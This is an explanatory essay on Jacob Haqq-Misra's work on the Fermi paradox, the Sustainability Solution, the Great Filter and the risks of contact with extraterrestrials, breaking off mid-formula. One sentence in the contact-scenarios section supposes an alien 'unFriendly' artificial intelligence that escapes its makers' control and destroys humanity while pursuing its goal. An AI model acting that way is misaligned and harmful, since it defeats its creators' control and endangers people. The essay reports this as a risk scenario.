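# Jacob Haqq-Misra on the Fermi paradox, contact with extraterrestrials and human survival

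## The Fermi paradox and the case for an empty galaxy before 2009

Jacob Haqq-Misra is an astrobiologist who studies what keeps a planet fit for life, on Earth and elsewhere. He earned degrees in astrophysics and computer science in his home city of Minneapolis, then a doctorate in meteorology and astrobiology at Penn State University in 2010. In 2009, while still a student, he co-founded the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, which he now directs. He told Thompson (2014), in *Down to Earth With*, that he wanted to do research without the constraints of a university or a government institute. He met Seth Baum in 2008, when both were graduate students at Penn State, and they have written together for years. Baum later co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilization as a whole. Haqq-Misra also told Thompson that searching for extraterrestrials has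 a practical benefit even if it finds nobody, because it gets people to think about the long term. He blames many environmental problems on a failure to do so.

Much of his work with Baum starts from the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) should have spread through the galaxy by now and the absence of any sign of it. ETI means any intelligent, technology-using life that did not originate on Earth. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who supposedly asked "Where are they?" at Los Alamos, though Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, warn that the story may be apocryphal. Gray, in *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, credits the argument to later writers, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler.

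In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) write that a technological civilization would need 1 to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy. The galaxy's thin disk, where the Sun lies, is about 10 billion years old, which is 100 times as long as the slowest expansion in that range would take.

### Hart's argument

Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Visitors may have come in the past, but none stayed. Hart thought the simplest explanation was that nobody else exists in the galaxy, and he defended it by trying to rule out every alternative.

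Hart argued that interstellar travel is feasible. He calculated the fuel needed by a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light. A ship of mass M would have a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc², and he assumed a third of that would go into moving the ship. Setting the two equal gives F ≈ 2.14 M, so ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 M. The ship also needs fuel to stop, which multiplies the total by 3.14 again, to about 9.9 M. That is roughly nine tons of fuel for each ton of ship, which Hart considered modest. The voyage to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would take 88 years, but travellers might spend it in suspended animation, or their descendants might finish the trip.

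It would take a remarkable coincidence, as Hart noted, for ETI to exist but not have had time to reach Earth. He imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, with each colony later sending out expeditions of its own. Without pauses between trips, the frontier would move outward at a tenth of light speed and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that figure. Hart rounded up to 2 million years and used that as his unit of time. If ETI have not had time to arrive, the galaxy's first spacefaring species appeared after some 5,000 units, and humans appeared less than one unit later.

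The remaining explanations concern behaviour. ETI might prefer contemplation to travel, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars. Hart replied that any such explanation has to hold for every civilization throughout its history, since a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. For example, if 10,000 civilizations have arisen and each independently has a 99.9% chance of never settling other stars, the chance that all of them stay at home is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

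But the calculation works only if civilizations are independent of one another. Hart's reply would not apply to a cause that affects them all alike, and much of the later debate has been a search for such a cause.

One candidate is the zoo hypothesis. John Ball (1973), in *The Zoo Hypothesis*, suggested that ETI may be almost everywhere and have set humanity aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo. He predicted that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found" (reprinted in Nielsen 2015, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*). Hart objected that a single civilization could break the rule, and that nobody had proposed a scientific test of the idea. Newman and Sagan partly answered both objections. A society millions of years ahead of all others might be able to enforce a ban on contact across the whole galaxy, whatever the others wanted. And if radio astronomers ever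 detected a civilization around another star, the hypothesis would be open to refutation. Until then, it explains little, because it accounts for the silence by assuming an authority that enforces it.

### Has anyone looked?

Written out in steps, the inference from silence to absence runs as follows:

1. If ETI exist, they are probably here.
2. If they are here, we have probably observed them.
3. We have not observed them.
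4. So they are not here, and therefore they do not exist.

Robert Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, attacked this argument on two grounds. The first is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because the ordinary logic of "if" and "not" has no place for the word "probably". Freitas also tried adding "probably" to every line. The third step then becomes "it is not the case that we have probably observed them", and he held that nobody can say whether this is true.

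This is correct as a point about deduction, but it weakens the paradox less than Freitas thought, because few people who find the paradox troubling take it for a strict proof. They can restate it in terms of odds. If there were no ETI, silence would be certain, so the observed silence multiplies the odds that ETI exist by the probability of silence if they do exist. If existing ETI would have had a 90% chance of showing up by now, the odds fall tenfold. If the chance was 1%, they hardly move. Freitas would not have accepted this restatement either, since nobody has the statistics on ETI needed to estimate that probability. Still, the restatement shows why his second ground is the stronger one.

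The reason is that little of the Solar System had been searched. ETI might explore with robotic probes, and Freitas took 1 to 10 metres as a reasonable size for one. The telescopic surveys of the time could have detected such an object only if it came within about 0.01 to 1 astronomical unit (the Earth–Sun distance) of Earth. He estimated that at least 99.999% of the orbital space around the Sun was unexplored for objects of this size. Mapping fine enough to show a probe covered less than 10% of the Earth's surface, 1% of the Moon and 0.1% of Mars, which left 99.96% of the Solar System's solid surface unexamined. Spacecraft have mapped far more of the Moon and Mars since 1985, but small objects in deep space remain hard to find.

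Probes are one thing, though, and settlers another. Hart's Fact A concerns beings who came to Earth and stayed, and a colony on Earth would be hard to miss. Haqq-Misra and Baum draw the same line: artifacts may yet turn up in the Solar System, but as far as anyone knows, no one has colonized it. Freitas therefore weakens the case against quiet visitors a good deal and the case against an expanding galactic civilization rather less. (He did point out that large artificial habitats in the asteroid belt would look just like asteroids.)

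Freitas wanted a programme to search for artifacts, as a branch of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence through signals or other traces. The radio astronomer Frank Drake had made the first SETI attempt in 1960, when he listened to two nearby stars. Hart drew the opposite lesson from Fact A and said an extensive radio search was probably a waste of time and money. METI, or messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately sending signals for others to receive. According to Ger, in *Science in Philosophy, Philosophy in Science*, Haqq-Misra has served on the advisory council of METI International, an organization devoted to the subject. He later took part in the dispute over whether anyone should transmit.

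### The assumption of growth

Step 1 of the inference, that ETI would be here if they existed, depends on how civilizations grow. Many writers in the 1960s and 1970s assumed exponential growth, in which a civilization grows by a fixed percentage each year. The best-known example is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by energy use. A Type I civilization uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star and Type III on the scale of a galaxy.

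Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, quote the reasoning behind it. Kardashev put Type I close to humanity's own consumption in 1964, about 4 × 10¹⁹ erg per second, or 4 × 10¹² watts. (Later writers moved Type I up to around 10¹⁶ watts, nearer to the sunlight that a planet receives.) The Sun's output, which defines Type II, is 4 × 10³³ erg per second, larger by a factor of 10¹⁴. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the time to get there is

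t = ln(10¹⁴) / 0.01 ≈ 32.2 / 0.01 ≈ 3,200 years.

A Type III civilization uses 4 × 10⁴⁴ erg per second, 10¹¹ times as much as Type II, and the same formula gives about 5,800 years from the start to reach it. Kardashev admitted the figures looked inordinately high, but saw no reason for growth to slow much.

The formula can equally be used to argue against itself, because a growth rate that seems slow in any one year would use up a star in less time than has passed since the pyramids were built. Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist who worked with Drake at the radio observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, interpreted such calculations this way.

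von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, asked whether a civilization could escape overcrowding by moving to other stars. He gave it perfect technology, with ships that travel at almost the speed of light, and let its population grow by 2% a year, the human rate at the time. The volume of space that it occupies must then also grow by 2% a year. For a sphere of radius R whose edge moves outward at speed v, the volume grows at the rate 3v/R. Setting v to the speed of light and the rate to 0.02 gives R = 150 light-years, or about 50 parsecs. Beyond that radius no ship is fast enough to keep up. Von Hoerner counted 30,000 habitable planets inside the sphere and found that 2% growth would fill them in 500 years.

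He seems to have mistaken the volume of a sphere that size, about 500,000 cubic parsecs, for the number of stars in it. At his density of 0.06 stars per cubic parsec, the sphere holds about 31,000 stars, and about 1,900 of those have a habitable planet at his rate of 6%. Growth then reaches the limit after roughly 380 years, so the correction helps his case.

Growth at home could not last much longer either. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that an advanced civilization might take apart a planet like Jupiter and build a shell around its star to catch all the starlight. Von Hoerner found that if energy use kept growing at 7% a year, the Western rate at the time, humanity would need the whole output of such a shell within 450 years. The limit on Earth is much lower, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. He estimated that this heat would warm the planet by 1 °C once consumption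 reached 317 times its level then, which would take only 82 years at 7% growth.

Von Hoerner's forecasts for Earth have fared badly. He noticed that the growth rate had risen in step with population for 2,000 years, and a curve of that kind reaches infinity at a definite date, which he put at 2026. He concluded that growth could not continue this way until then. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial*, compared the curve with the record and found a population of about 7.5 billion, where the curve predicted about 25 billion. Growth had slowed without a catastrophe. In a way, this supports the broader argument, since fast growth did turn out to be temporary.

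However, von Hoerner's limit does not fully answer Hart, because it caps the rate of growth without stopping the frontier from moving. The same expression, 3v/R, shows that a frontier moving at a steady speed needs little growth once it is far from home. With Hart's ships at a tenth of light speed, a civilization that has spread 1,000 light-years has to grow by only 0.03% a year to keep expanding at full speed. Von Hoerner turned to psychology to explain why expansion might stop. He suggested that civilizations that survive overcrowding, nuclear weapons and genetic decline would have to become so stable and sober that they would lose the desire for any great enterprise. He offered this as a possibility and hoped that it was wrong. Hart had ruled out this sort of explanation, and his objection holds unless the pressure towards stability affects every civilization.

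William Newman and Carl Sagan responded to Hart with a mathematical study, issued as a report in 1978 and published in the journal *Icarus* in 1981. They argued that he had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of a frontier, which advances more slowly because colonies need time before they can found colonies of their own. For example, the Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled Iberia, Iberians reached America, and Americans sent probes to the planets, with centuries or millennia between one step and the next.

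Newman and Sagan borrowed their equations from ecology, where similar ones describe how muskrats spread. The population of each region grows at a rate γ until it reaches the most that its environment can support. People diffuse from crowded regions to emptier ones at a pace set by a coefficient D, which depends on the share of the population that emigrates each year and on the distance between habitable worlds. The solution is a wave of settlement that moves at a steady speed of about √(Dγ), which the speed of the ships hardly affects. Newman and Sagan assumed that the population grows by 0.01% a year and that one person in 100 million emigrates each year, as if Earth launched 10,000 people once a century. The frontier then advances about a millionth of a parsec per year, some 30,000 times slower than Hart's.

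On these figures, the nearest civilization would have to keep expanding for more than 30 million years to reach Earth. With no population growth, it would need 13 billion years, longer than the galaxy's disk has existed. Newman and Sagan doubted that many civilizations last that long, and thought that any that do would have lost interest in colonies. They concluded that the galaxy may hold empires of many thousands of worlds that have not reached Earth.

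Newman and Sagan called their result's dependence on its parameters "entrancingly weak", and a tenfold change in emigration does alter the result by little more than a factor of two. But nobody knows the emigration rate to within a factor of ten. If people leave at the rate of the European settlement of North America in the eighteenth century, and travel ten times as far between colonies, the required lifetime drops from 30 million years to about 100,000. In a rival simulation by Eric Jones in 1976, a single expansionist power filled the galaxy in around 10 million years, using ships as fast as Hart's. Jones let every crowded planet send out colonists, whereas Newman and Sagan let only the frontier worlds do so, because they expected the old core to need all its resources.

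By the early 1980s, the case for an empty galaxy rested on a guess about whether old, crowded societies keep expanding, and humanity was the only known example. Haqq-Misra and Baum returned to this question in 2009 and proposed that fast growth cannot last, an idea they named the Sustainability Solution.

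## The 2009 argument that rapid growth cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum published the Sustainability Solution in February 2009, in five pages of the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. They offered no new data and no model. Their target was an assumption Hart had made in passing, that ETI would have settled the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". Their argument has four steps:

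1. People expect ETI to fill the galaxy because they expect exponential expansion, and they expect it because humans expanded that way.
2. Exponential growth in human populations often, and perhaps always, comes to an end. A society cannot keep using resources faster than the Earth supplies them, and the supply is at most constant, because the planet has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a fixed rate.
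3. Some human groups do not grow exponentially at all. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert are an example, and they are as intelligent as anyone else. Growth of the world population is also slowing.
4. If ETI face similar constraints, their growth must also slow down or end in collapse. Either way, they could exist without filling the galaxy today.

Haqq-Misra and Baum treat expansion through space as part of the same process as growth in population and resource use, because shortages push people to migrate and empty land lets their numbers rise. Much of the later criticism concerns this link between expansion and growth.

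Few people dispute that exponential growth has to end, but it is less clear whether it ends in a plateau or a collapse, and how far a civilization can spread before then.

### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is the only collapse that Haqq-Misra and Baum describe by name, and they took the example from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*. In the usual version, the islanders grew to about 15,000, cut down their forests, and fell into famine and war in the 1600s, which only 10 to 20% survived.

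Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this with DNA. A population crash leaves a mark in the genomes of later generations, because they descend from few survivors. The team sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders, probably born before the 1860s, whose remains are in a Paris museum. They estimated how the breeding population had changed over 100 generations, then simulated histories with and without a crash in the 1600s. Histories in which the crash left 10% or 50% of the people did not fit the data. In the history that fit best, there was no crash, and the population grew by less than 0.3% a year after the first settlers arrived. The population did crash in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110.

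The genomes provide no evidence about what happened to the forests, which did disappear. But a small society on a finite island damaged its environment and kept growing slowly, so the case is now an example of step 3 of the 2009 argument rather than of collapse.

### What the argument rules out

Haqq-Misra and Baum rewrote the inference from silence so that it covers only fast-growing ETI:

1. If fast-growing ETI exist, they are here.
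2. If they are here, we have observed them.
3. We have not observed them.
4. So they are not here, and therefore they do not exist.

They add that even this version is not logically valid, because nobody can prove that fast-growing ETI have gone unobserved. Strictly speaking, that questions whether line 3 is true. Without the word "probably", which had troubled Freitas, the argument's conclusion does follow from its premises. But the premises may well be false. Under the zoo hypothesis, for example, ETI could be here and hiding.

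The argument allows for two kinds of ETI. Some may grow slowly, either because they always did or because they slowed down in time to avoid collapse. Others may have spread quickly and collapsed, leaving what Haqq-Misra and Baum call a graveyard civilization. *Where Have All the Aliens Gone?*, their popular version of the argument, published in *Sky & Telescope* in January 2010, places the collapse at the point where the galaxy is full and no new resources remain. The rise and fall would take millions of years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age, so humans would probably have missed it.

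These possibilities led them to favour searching the Solar System for probes. Radio searches can find only civilizations that broadcast, and a collapse might end the broadcasts, although survivors or automatic transmitters could continue them. Oxygen and methane in a distant planet's atmosphere would probably outlast a collapse, but they are signs of life, not intelligence. An alien probe would be close to conclusive evidence of intelligence, and it could come from a civilization that still exists or one that has died out.

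This advice leaves it unclear why no slow-growing civilizations would have sent settlers to other stars, since any that can send working probes there already have much of what they need to send settlers.

### Need-SD

Haqq-Misra and Baum also drew the lesson that human civilization needs to move to sustainable development to avoid collapse, a proposition they labelled Need-SD. Need-SD leaves open whether people ought to avoid collapse, though Haqq-Misra and Baum would make avoiding it civilization's top priority. They hold that the silence makes Need-SD more likely without proving it, because there is a greater-than-zero chance that unsustainable growth explains the silence.

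A greater-than-zero chance is not quite enough. The silence must also be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Let L be the hypothesis that rapid growth always fails before anyone can settle the galaxy permanently. Then

odds of L after = odds of L before × P(silence if L is true) / P(silence if L is false).

Silence is close to certain if L is true, but if L is false it needs another explanation, such as the absence of any other civilization. If L starts with a probability of 50% and silence would have a 10% chance if L were false, observing silence raises the probability of L to 91%. If silence would have a 90% chance even if L were false, the probability of L rises only to 53%. People who already think that intelligent life is very rare should therefore learn almost nothing about sustainability from the silence.

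There is also a gap between L and Need-SD, and the paper's three reservations mostly concern it. Humanity might collapse for unrelated reasons, such as an asteroid impact. The limits to growth might lie beyond the planet, so a civilization could safely grow until it had filled its solar system. And sustained exponential growth might be possible even if nobody in the galaxy has achieved it.

The asteroid objection is the weakest of these. It shows only that sustainable development may not be enough to prevent collapse, which is compatible with Need-SD, the claim that it is necessary. The possibility of limits beyond the planet is much more damaging. If the collapse comes only when the galaxy is full, as in the *Sky & Telescope* version, then for millions of years the silence gives humanity no reason to restrain its growth.

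### Does the paradox need exponential growth?

As an illustration of exponential growth, Haqq-Misra and Baum quote Hart's description of a frontier that moves outward at a tenth of the speed of light. But a frontier like this does not produce exponential growth. The volume behind it rises only with the cube of time, so the growth rate keeps falling, as it did for von Hoerner's sphere. After 500,000 years, the volume needs another 130,000 years to double. (The galaxy is a flat disk, so growth would slow further once the frontier reached the top and bottom of it.)

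Exponential growth would not have to be fast either for a civilization to have filled the galaxy long ago. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and it takes 37 doublings to get from one settled star to 100 billion. Doing that in 100 million years, or 1% of the age of the disk, would require one doubling every 2.7 million years, which is growth of 0.000025% a year. The human population grew about 3,500 times as fast over the last 10,000 years, according to figures in the *Sky & Telescope* article.

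This is a serious problem for the Sustainability Solution. If "faster-growth" means growth that exhausts a planet in centuries, it is unsustainable, but the paradox does not depend on it. The term could also mean any growth that would have filled the galaxy by now, which the paradox does require, but nothing that happened on Earth shows that such growth is unsustainable.

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, made a similar objection with a model of settlement. They assumed that each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, at about 30 kilometres per second (a ten-thousandth of the speed of light), with a range of 33 light-years and no technical progress. Stars drift past one another about as fast as these ships travel, so each colony spreads the settlement as it moves and keeps meeting new stars.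 Newman and Sagan had treated the stars as fixed. On Wright and Mullan's assumptions, one civilization fills the galaxy in 100 million to 1 billion years. The population of a mature colony never has to grow, and sustainable living would speed up the process because long-lived colonies send out more ships.

Wright and colleagues also rejected the link between migration and crowding. Spaceships could never carry enough people to relieve an overpopulated planet. Europeans settled the Americas and Australia for many reasons, once they had ships that could make the crossing, and not mainly because Europe was full.

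### One exception is enough

Hart had allowed no exceptions to an explanation based on behaviour. Wright and colleagues call the failure to meet this standard the "monocultural fallacy", and they apply it within species as well as between them. Colonies light-years apart cannot share a government or an economy, so there is no reason for them all to make the same choices or fail together. They put three demands to anyone who explains the silence by sustainability:

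- Name a mechanism that makes fast-growing civilizations collapse inevitably.
- Explain why it stops settlement of the galaxy, and not just growth at home.
- Explain why it works on every species, and on every colony of each species.

Readers of Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, had raised some of the same points soon after the 2009 paper appeared. One observed that survivors of a collapse could rebuild within 10,000 years and try again. Another complained that the authors had made their argument about Earth and barely explored how it applied to an interstellar civilization.

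Haqq-Misra and Baum answer Hart better than most people who explain the silence by behaviour, because physical limits on growth apply to every species. But these limits only restrict how fast a population or its energy use can grow in one place, so a stable colony could still launch a ship once every 10,000 years. To explain the silence, every stable society would also have to choose never to do so, and Hart's objection applies to that claim because it is about motives.

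Haqq-Misra later accepted the standard himself. In *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020), Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman list possible obstacles to settling the galaxy, including cost, politics and the difficulty of interstellar travel. They write that any such obstacle must hold in all planetary systems, since otherwise "a single exception would lead to a visibly settled galaxy".

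A more promising defence relies on how long colonies last. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank, Wright and colleagues (2019) simulated settlement among moving stars. They confirmed that settlers in ships no faster than today's interplanetary probes could fill the galaxy in about a billion years or less. But if settlements die out and only some star systems are suitable, the galaxy can reach a balance in which civilizations persist and many systems stay empty. For example, if 3% of systems are suitable and a settlement lasts a million years, a given system has about a 10% chance of going a million years without settlers. In one run, settlers survived in a few clusters where neighbours kept resettling one another, and the chance of a system going unsettled for that long was 89%.

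A million years is a short time in Earth's history, but a brief settlement billions of years ago would almost certainly have left no record in the rocks. So Hart's Fact A can be true in an inhabited galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum could use this result, since unsustainable colonies would be short-lived, but they would need to show that settlements usually die before they can found more than about one successor. Nobody has evidence on that.

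### Limits on a planet and limits in space

The closest thing to a reply from Haqq-Misra's side was the 2018 paper that revisited von Hoerner's forecasts. Its lead author, Brendan Mullan, was also second author on the critique by Wright and colleagues. Mullan and Haqq-Misra found that world energy use grew by about 2.6% a year from 1850 to 2015, well below von Hoerner's 7%. They then calculated when the waste heat would become intolerable.

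The Earth has to radiate away all the sunlight it absorbs, A, plus all the power P that people produce from other sources. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if the planet's other properties stay the same,

P/A = (1 + ΔT/T)⁴ − 1.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra assumed that people could endure at most 12 °C of warming across the planet. Starting from an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, energy use would cause that much warming if it reached about 18% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is roughly a thousand times what people use now. Energy use growing at 2.6% a year would reach that level by 2290.

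Solar power would not help for long. Perfectly black collectors would cause the same warming by about 2330, because they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Collectors as reflective as the Earth is now would add no heat, but they would cover the whole planet by about 2350. If growth continued in space, humanity would use the energy output of a star by 3140 and of a galaxy by 4030. The last step is impossible because no ship could cross the galaxy in time.

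Mullan and Haqq-Misra conclude that the Sustainability Solution is "a compelling possibility". Their figures strengthen the case that energy use cannot keep growing near its historical rate. But they also plot a curve on which consumption levels off at a few times its present value and never reaches the heat limit, and they mention the option of leaving Earth alone and building solar collectors in space. A civilization would not have to collapse or stay on its home planet in either case. Wright and colleagues had made much the same point in 2014, arguing that the limits a species faces on its planet expand enormously once it leaves.

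The energy argument is better at explaining why no one has detected a civilization that uses much of a galaxy's starlight. Such a civilization would have to give off the energy as infrared waste heat, which telescopes could detect. Mullan and Haqq-Misra noted that searches had found no sign of this, as their hypothesis predicts. The limits have since become much tighter. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and found no waste heat in any. In galaxies that have largely stopped forming stars and have no dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit was 0.3% of the starlight. They estimate that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have civilizations using a quarter of the starlight.

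So civilizations that use energy on a galactic scale are rare or absent, which fits the Sustainability Solution and an empty universe equally well. A galaxy full of colonies that use little energy would produce the same result, so this is weak evidence about whether anyone has settled other star systems.

*The Grass of the Universe*, a philosophical study by Likavčan (2025), takes the idea of frugality further. It suggests that a technosphere (all of a civilization's technology, taken as one physical system) lasts only if it becomes part of the biosphere again. Likavčan's model is the cyanobacteria that filled Earth's air with oxygen, which was poisonous waste to most life until organisms evolved that could use it. A mature technology might similarly fit into its planet's cycles so well that astronomers could not tell it from nature. Likavčan also thinks sustainability is too narrow a goal,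 because it usually concerns human needs, and would put more weight on keeping the planet habitable for complex life in general.

Likavčan presents the folding back as speculation, and astronomers could not test it, since such a civilization would look like nature. He also goes beyond his source when he says that the Sustainability Solution rules out settling other solar systems. Haqq-Misra and Baum say explicitly that a slow-growing humanity could still colonize space. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, whom Likavčan cites, disagrees with Haqq-Misra and Baum and sees large structures around stars as a better route to sustainability than giving up growth.

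### The Great Filter

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson linked the silence to human prospects in another way. He argued that if no one has settled the galaxy, at least one step between lifeless matter and galactic settlement must be extremely improbable. He called this the Great Filter. It may lie behind humanity, for instance at the origin of life, or it may lie ahead. Much of the literature is about what could lie ahead, and not every proposal involves too much growth. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes depopulation.

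The 2020 paper by Haqq-Misra and colleagues asks how telescopes could help locate the filter. They define two fractions: the share of habitable planets that have life, and the share of inhabited planets with detectable technology. If a survey finds no life on N planets, the number needed to show with confidence c that the share with life is below η is

N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η).

Astronomers would have to search about 60 planets without finding life to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of planets have it. The largest version of LUVOIR, a space telescope that NASA was then studying, might have been able to search that many. A limit on technology is harder to set, because only inhabited planets count toward it. If every planet had life, finding no technology on 60 planets would show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of inhabited planets have it. If only one planet in 20 had life,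 the same search would cover only about three inhabited planets, and the limit would rise to 64%.

The authors work through the four possible outcomes:

| Life | Technology on inhabited planets | Where the filter probably lies | Planets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Behind us, or there is none | About 50 |
| Common | Rare | Close to us, in the recent past or the future | About 100 |
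| Rare | Common | Behind us, at the origin of life | About 300 |
| Rare | Rare | Unclear: humans may be among the first, and a filter may still lie ahead | About 3,000 |

The second case, in which life is widespread but technology is very rare, is the worrying one. Even then, there might be sustainable civilizations that astronomers cannot recognize.

Hanson, however, thought that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, while Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that finding many technological planets would be a cause for celebration. They disagree about what the filter is supposed to prevent. As Hanson reasoned, if other civilizations are common and none has settled the galaxy, something must stop them after they reach humanity's stage. But it does not have to kill them. Interstellar travel may be too difficult, or civilizations may stop expanding in order to survive. Finding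 many old civilizations that never spread across the galaxy would make it more likely that humanity will last, though less likely that it will ever settle the galaxy.

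## Contact with extraterrestrials and the risks of sending messages, 2011 to 2026

Old civilizations elsewhere would be an encouraging sign that humanity can last a long time, but meeting one could be dangerous. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) collected the ways such a meeting might go. Baum led the work, and Shawn Domagal-Goldman was a postdoctoral researcher at NASA. The three counted as contact anything extraterrestrials do that affects humanity, including sending a distant signal that nobody answers. They complained that many earlier writers had assumed a single outcome that reflected their own hopes or fears.

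They used scenario analysis, which describes many possible outcomes so that people will recognize the pattern if something similar happens. They sorted the outcomes into beneficial, neutral and harmful, but did not estimate how likely any outcome was or how much good or harm it would do. The harmful list is the longest, but they warn readers not to infer from this that harm is likely.

They do assume that ETI would be far more advanced than humans. People have had radio for only about a century, so any civilization humanity meets has probably had technology for much longer. Humanity would almost certainly lose a fight, so the outcome of contact depends mainly on what the ETI want.

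### The scenarios

The mildest benefit of contact is learning that extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) exists. Some people might feel harmed by the discovery because their religion gives humans a unique place in the universe. Baum and colleagues reply that the existence of ETI contradicts such a belief whether or not anyone has detected it, though they concede that the news could start conflicts. Friendly ETI might also send advice on how to survive dangerous technology.

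Contact could be neutral if extraterrestrials hide, as in the zoo hypothesis, or if they are dull. For example, astronomers might pick up a planet's stray broadcasts and find only the equivalent of old television shows.

Selfish ETI, who value only their own lives and welfare, might kill, enslave or eat people. Baum and colleagues give some reasons to doubt this. ETI may be unable to digest Earth's organic molecules, and a civilization that can cross interstellar space should already have solved its problems with food and labour. But selfish ETI might have other motives, such as spreading a religion or getting rid of future rivals.

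"Universalist" ETI value something, such as life or happiness, equally wherever it occurs. They could still be a threat, because they might calculate that Earth's resources could support more lives without humans. If they value civilizations, they would normally want humanity to survive, but they might destroy it to protect others from its expansion. They would have reason to strike before humans spread, and rising carbon dioxide in Earth's atmosphere could alert them.

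The distances make an early strike difficult. Observers 100 light-years away see Earth as it was a century ago, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 1,000 years to get here. By the time they arrived, humans would have had 1,100 years to spread since that light left Earth. An early strike works only if the ETI are very close, travel much faster or already have weapons nearby.

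ETI could also do harm by accident. They might carry a disease, although one that evolved on another world might be unable to infect anything on Earth. Or a benevolent civilization might lose control of an "unFriendly" artificial intelligence, which would pursue whatever goal it had. Baum and colleagues think such a machine would probably destroy humanity, because its goal would be extremely unlikely to suit humans. They note that even people who tried hard might struggle to specify a goal that benefits humans.

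Hart's argument also applies to this scenario, because if such accidents were common, a runaway machine should have reached Earth long ago. But the fact that none has is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here if one had.

### Are long-lived civilizations safer?

Baum and colleagues also give a reason for optimism, which they draw from the Sustainability Solution:

1. Rapid expansion cannot last, so any ETI that humans meet probably live within their limits.
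2. On Earth, sustainable societies tend to protect their ecosystems and have less need to expand in search of resources.
3. So ETI are less likely to destroy humanity for its resources.

They allow two exceptions. A civilization might have collapsed, recovered and begun to expand rapidly again. Or it might be "maximally expansive", growing as fast as it sustainably can along a frontier like the one Newman and Sagan modelled. Such a civilization would probably consume Earth's resources and destroy humanity if people got in the way.

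The second exception weakens the argument more than they acknowledge, because the civilizations that reach Earth are not a random sample. If 999 civilizations in 1,000 stay in their own planetary systems and one expands as far as it can, every settler who reaches Earth comes from that one. The argument is more reassuring about radio contact, since a signal could come from any of the thousand, but a civilization that can only send signals has few ways to take anyone's resources.

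Step 2 also has a gap. Baum and colleagues distinguish people who protect an ecosystem for its own sake from people who protect it because they depend on it. ETI of the second kind might look after their own planet carefully but have no reason to spare Earth.

### What they recommended

Baum and colleagues advised that first messages should perhaps contain only simple mathematics. Earlier messages had described the structure of DNA, which a malicious listener might use to design a biological weapon. They also advised humanity to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, in particular by limiting greenhouse gas emissions, though they acknowledged there may be much stronger reasons to limit them. They added that messages should not deny the environmental damage humans have caused, in case extraterrestrials can already see it and recognize the lie.

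This advice is hard to judge without probabilities. Keeping human biology secret protects against malicious ETI but could also prevent friendly ETI from warning humanity about a disease they might carry. Baum and colleagues recognized the problem and called for a formal risk analysis.

The greenhouse gas scenario made the paper briefly famous. Baum recounts in *2011 ET Scenarios media* that Haqq-Misra corrected a typo in the online preprint, which put it at the top of a list of new papers, where a *Guardian* journalist noticed it. The newspaper called it a NASA report in a sub-headline, and The World reported in *A NASA study reviews scenarios for alien contact, and it’s not pretty* (2011) that the agency had commissioned it. NASA denied this. In a statement reprinted in Universe Today's *No, NASA is Not Predicting We’ll be Destroyed by Aliens*, Domagal-Goldman explained that he had worked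 on the paper in his free time, without NASA money, and apologized for listing NASA Headquarters as his affiliation. He thought the attack scenario was unlikely.

### How far Earth's signals carry

Whether a message adds to the danger depends partly on how visible Earth already is. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, which the journal *Space Policy* published in 2013, compared deliberate messages with ordinary radio emissions. The greatest distance r at which a given receiver can detect a signal follows

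r ∝ √(PG / Bν),

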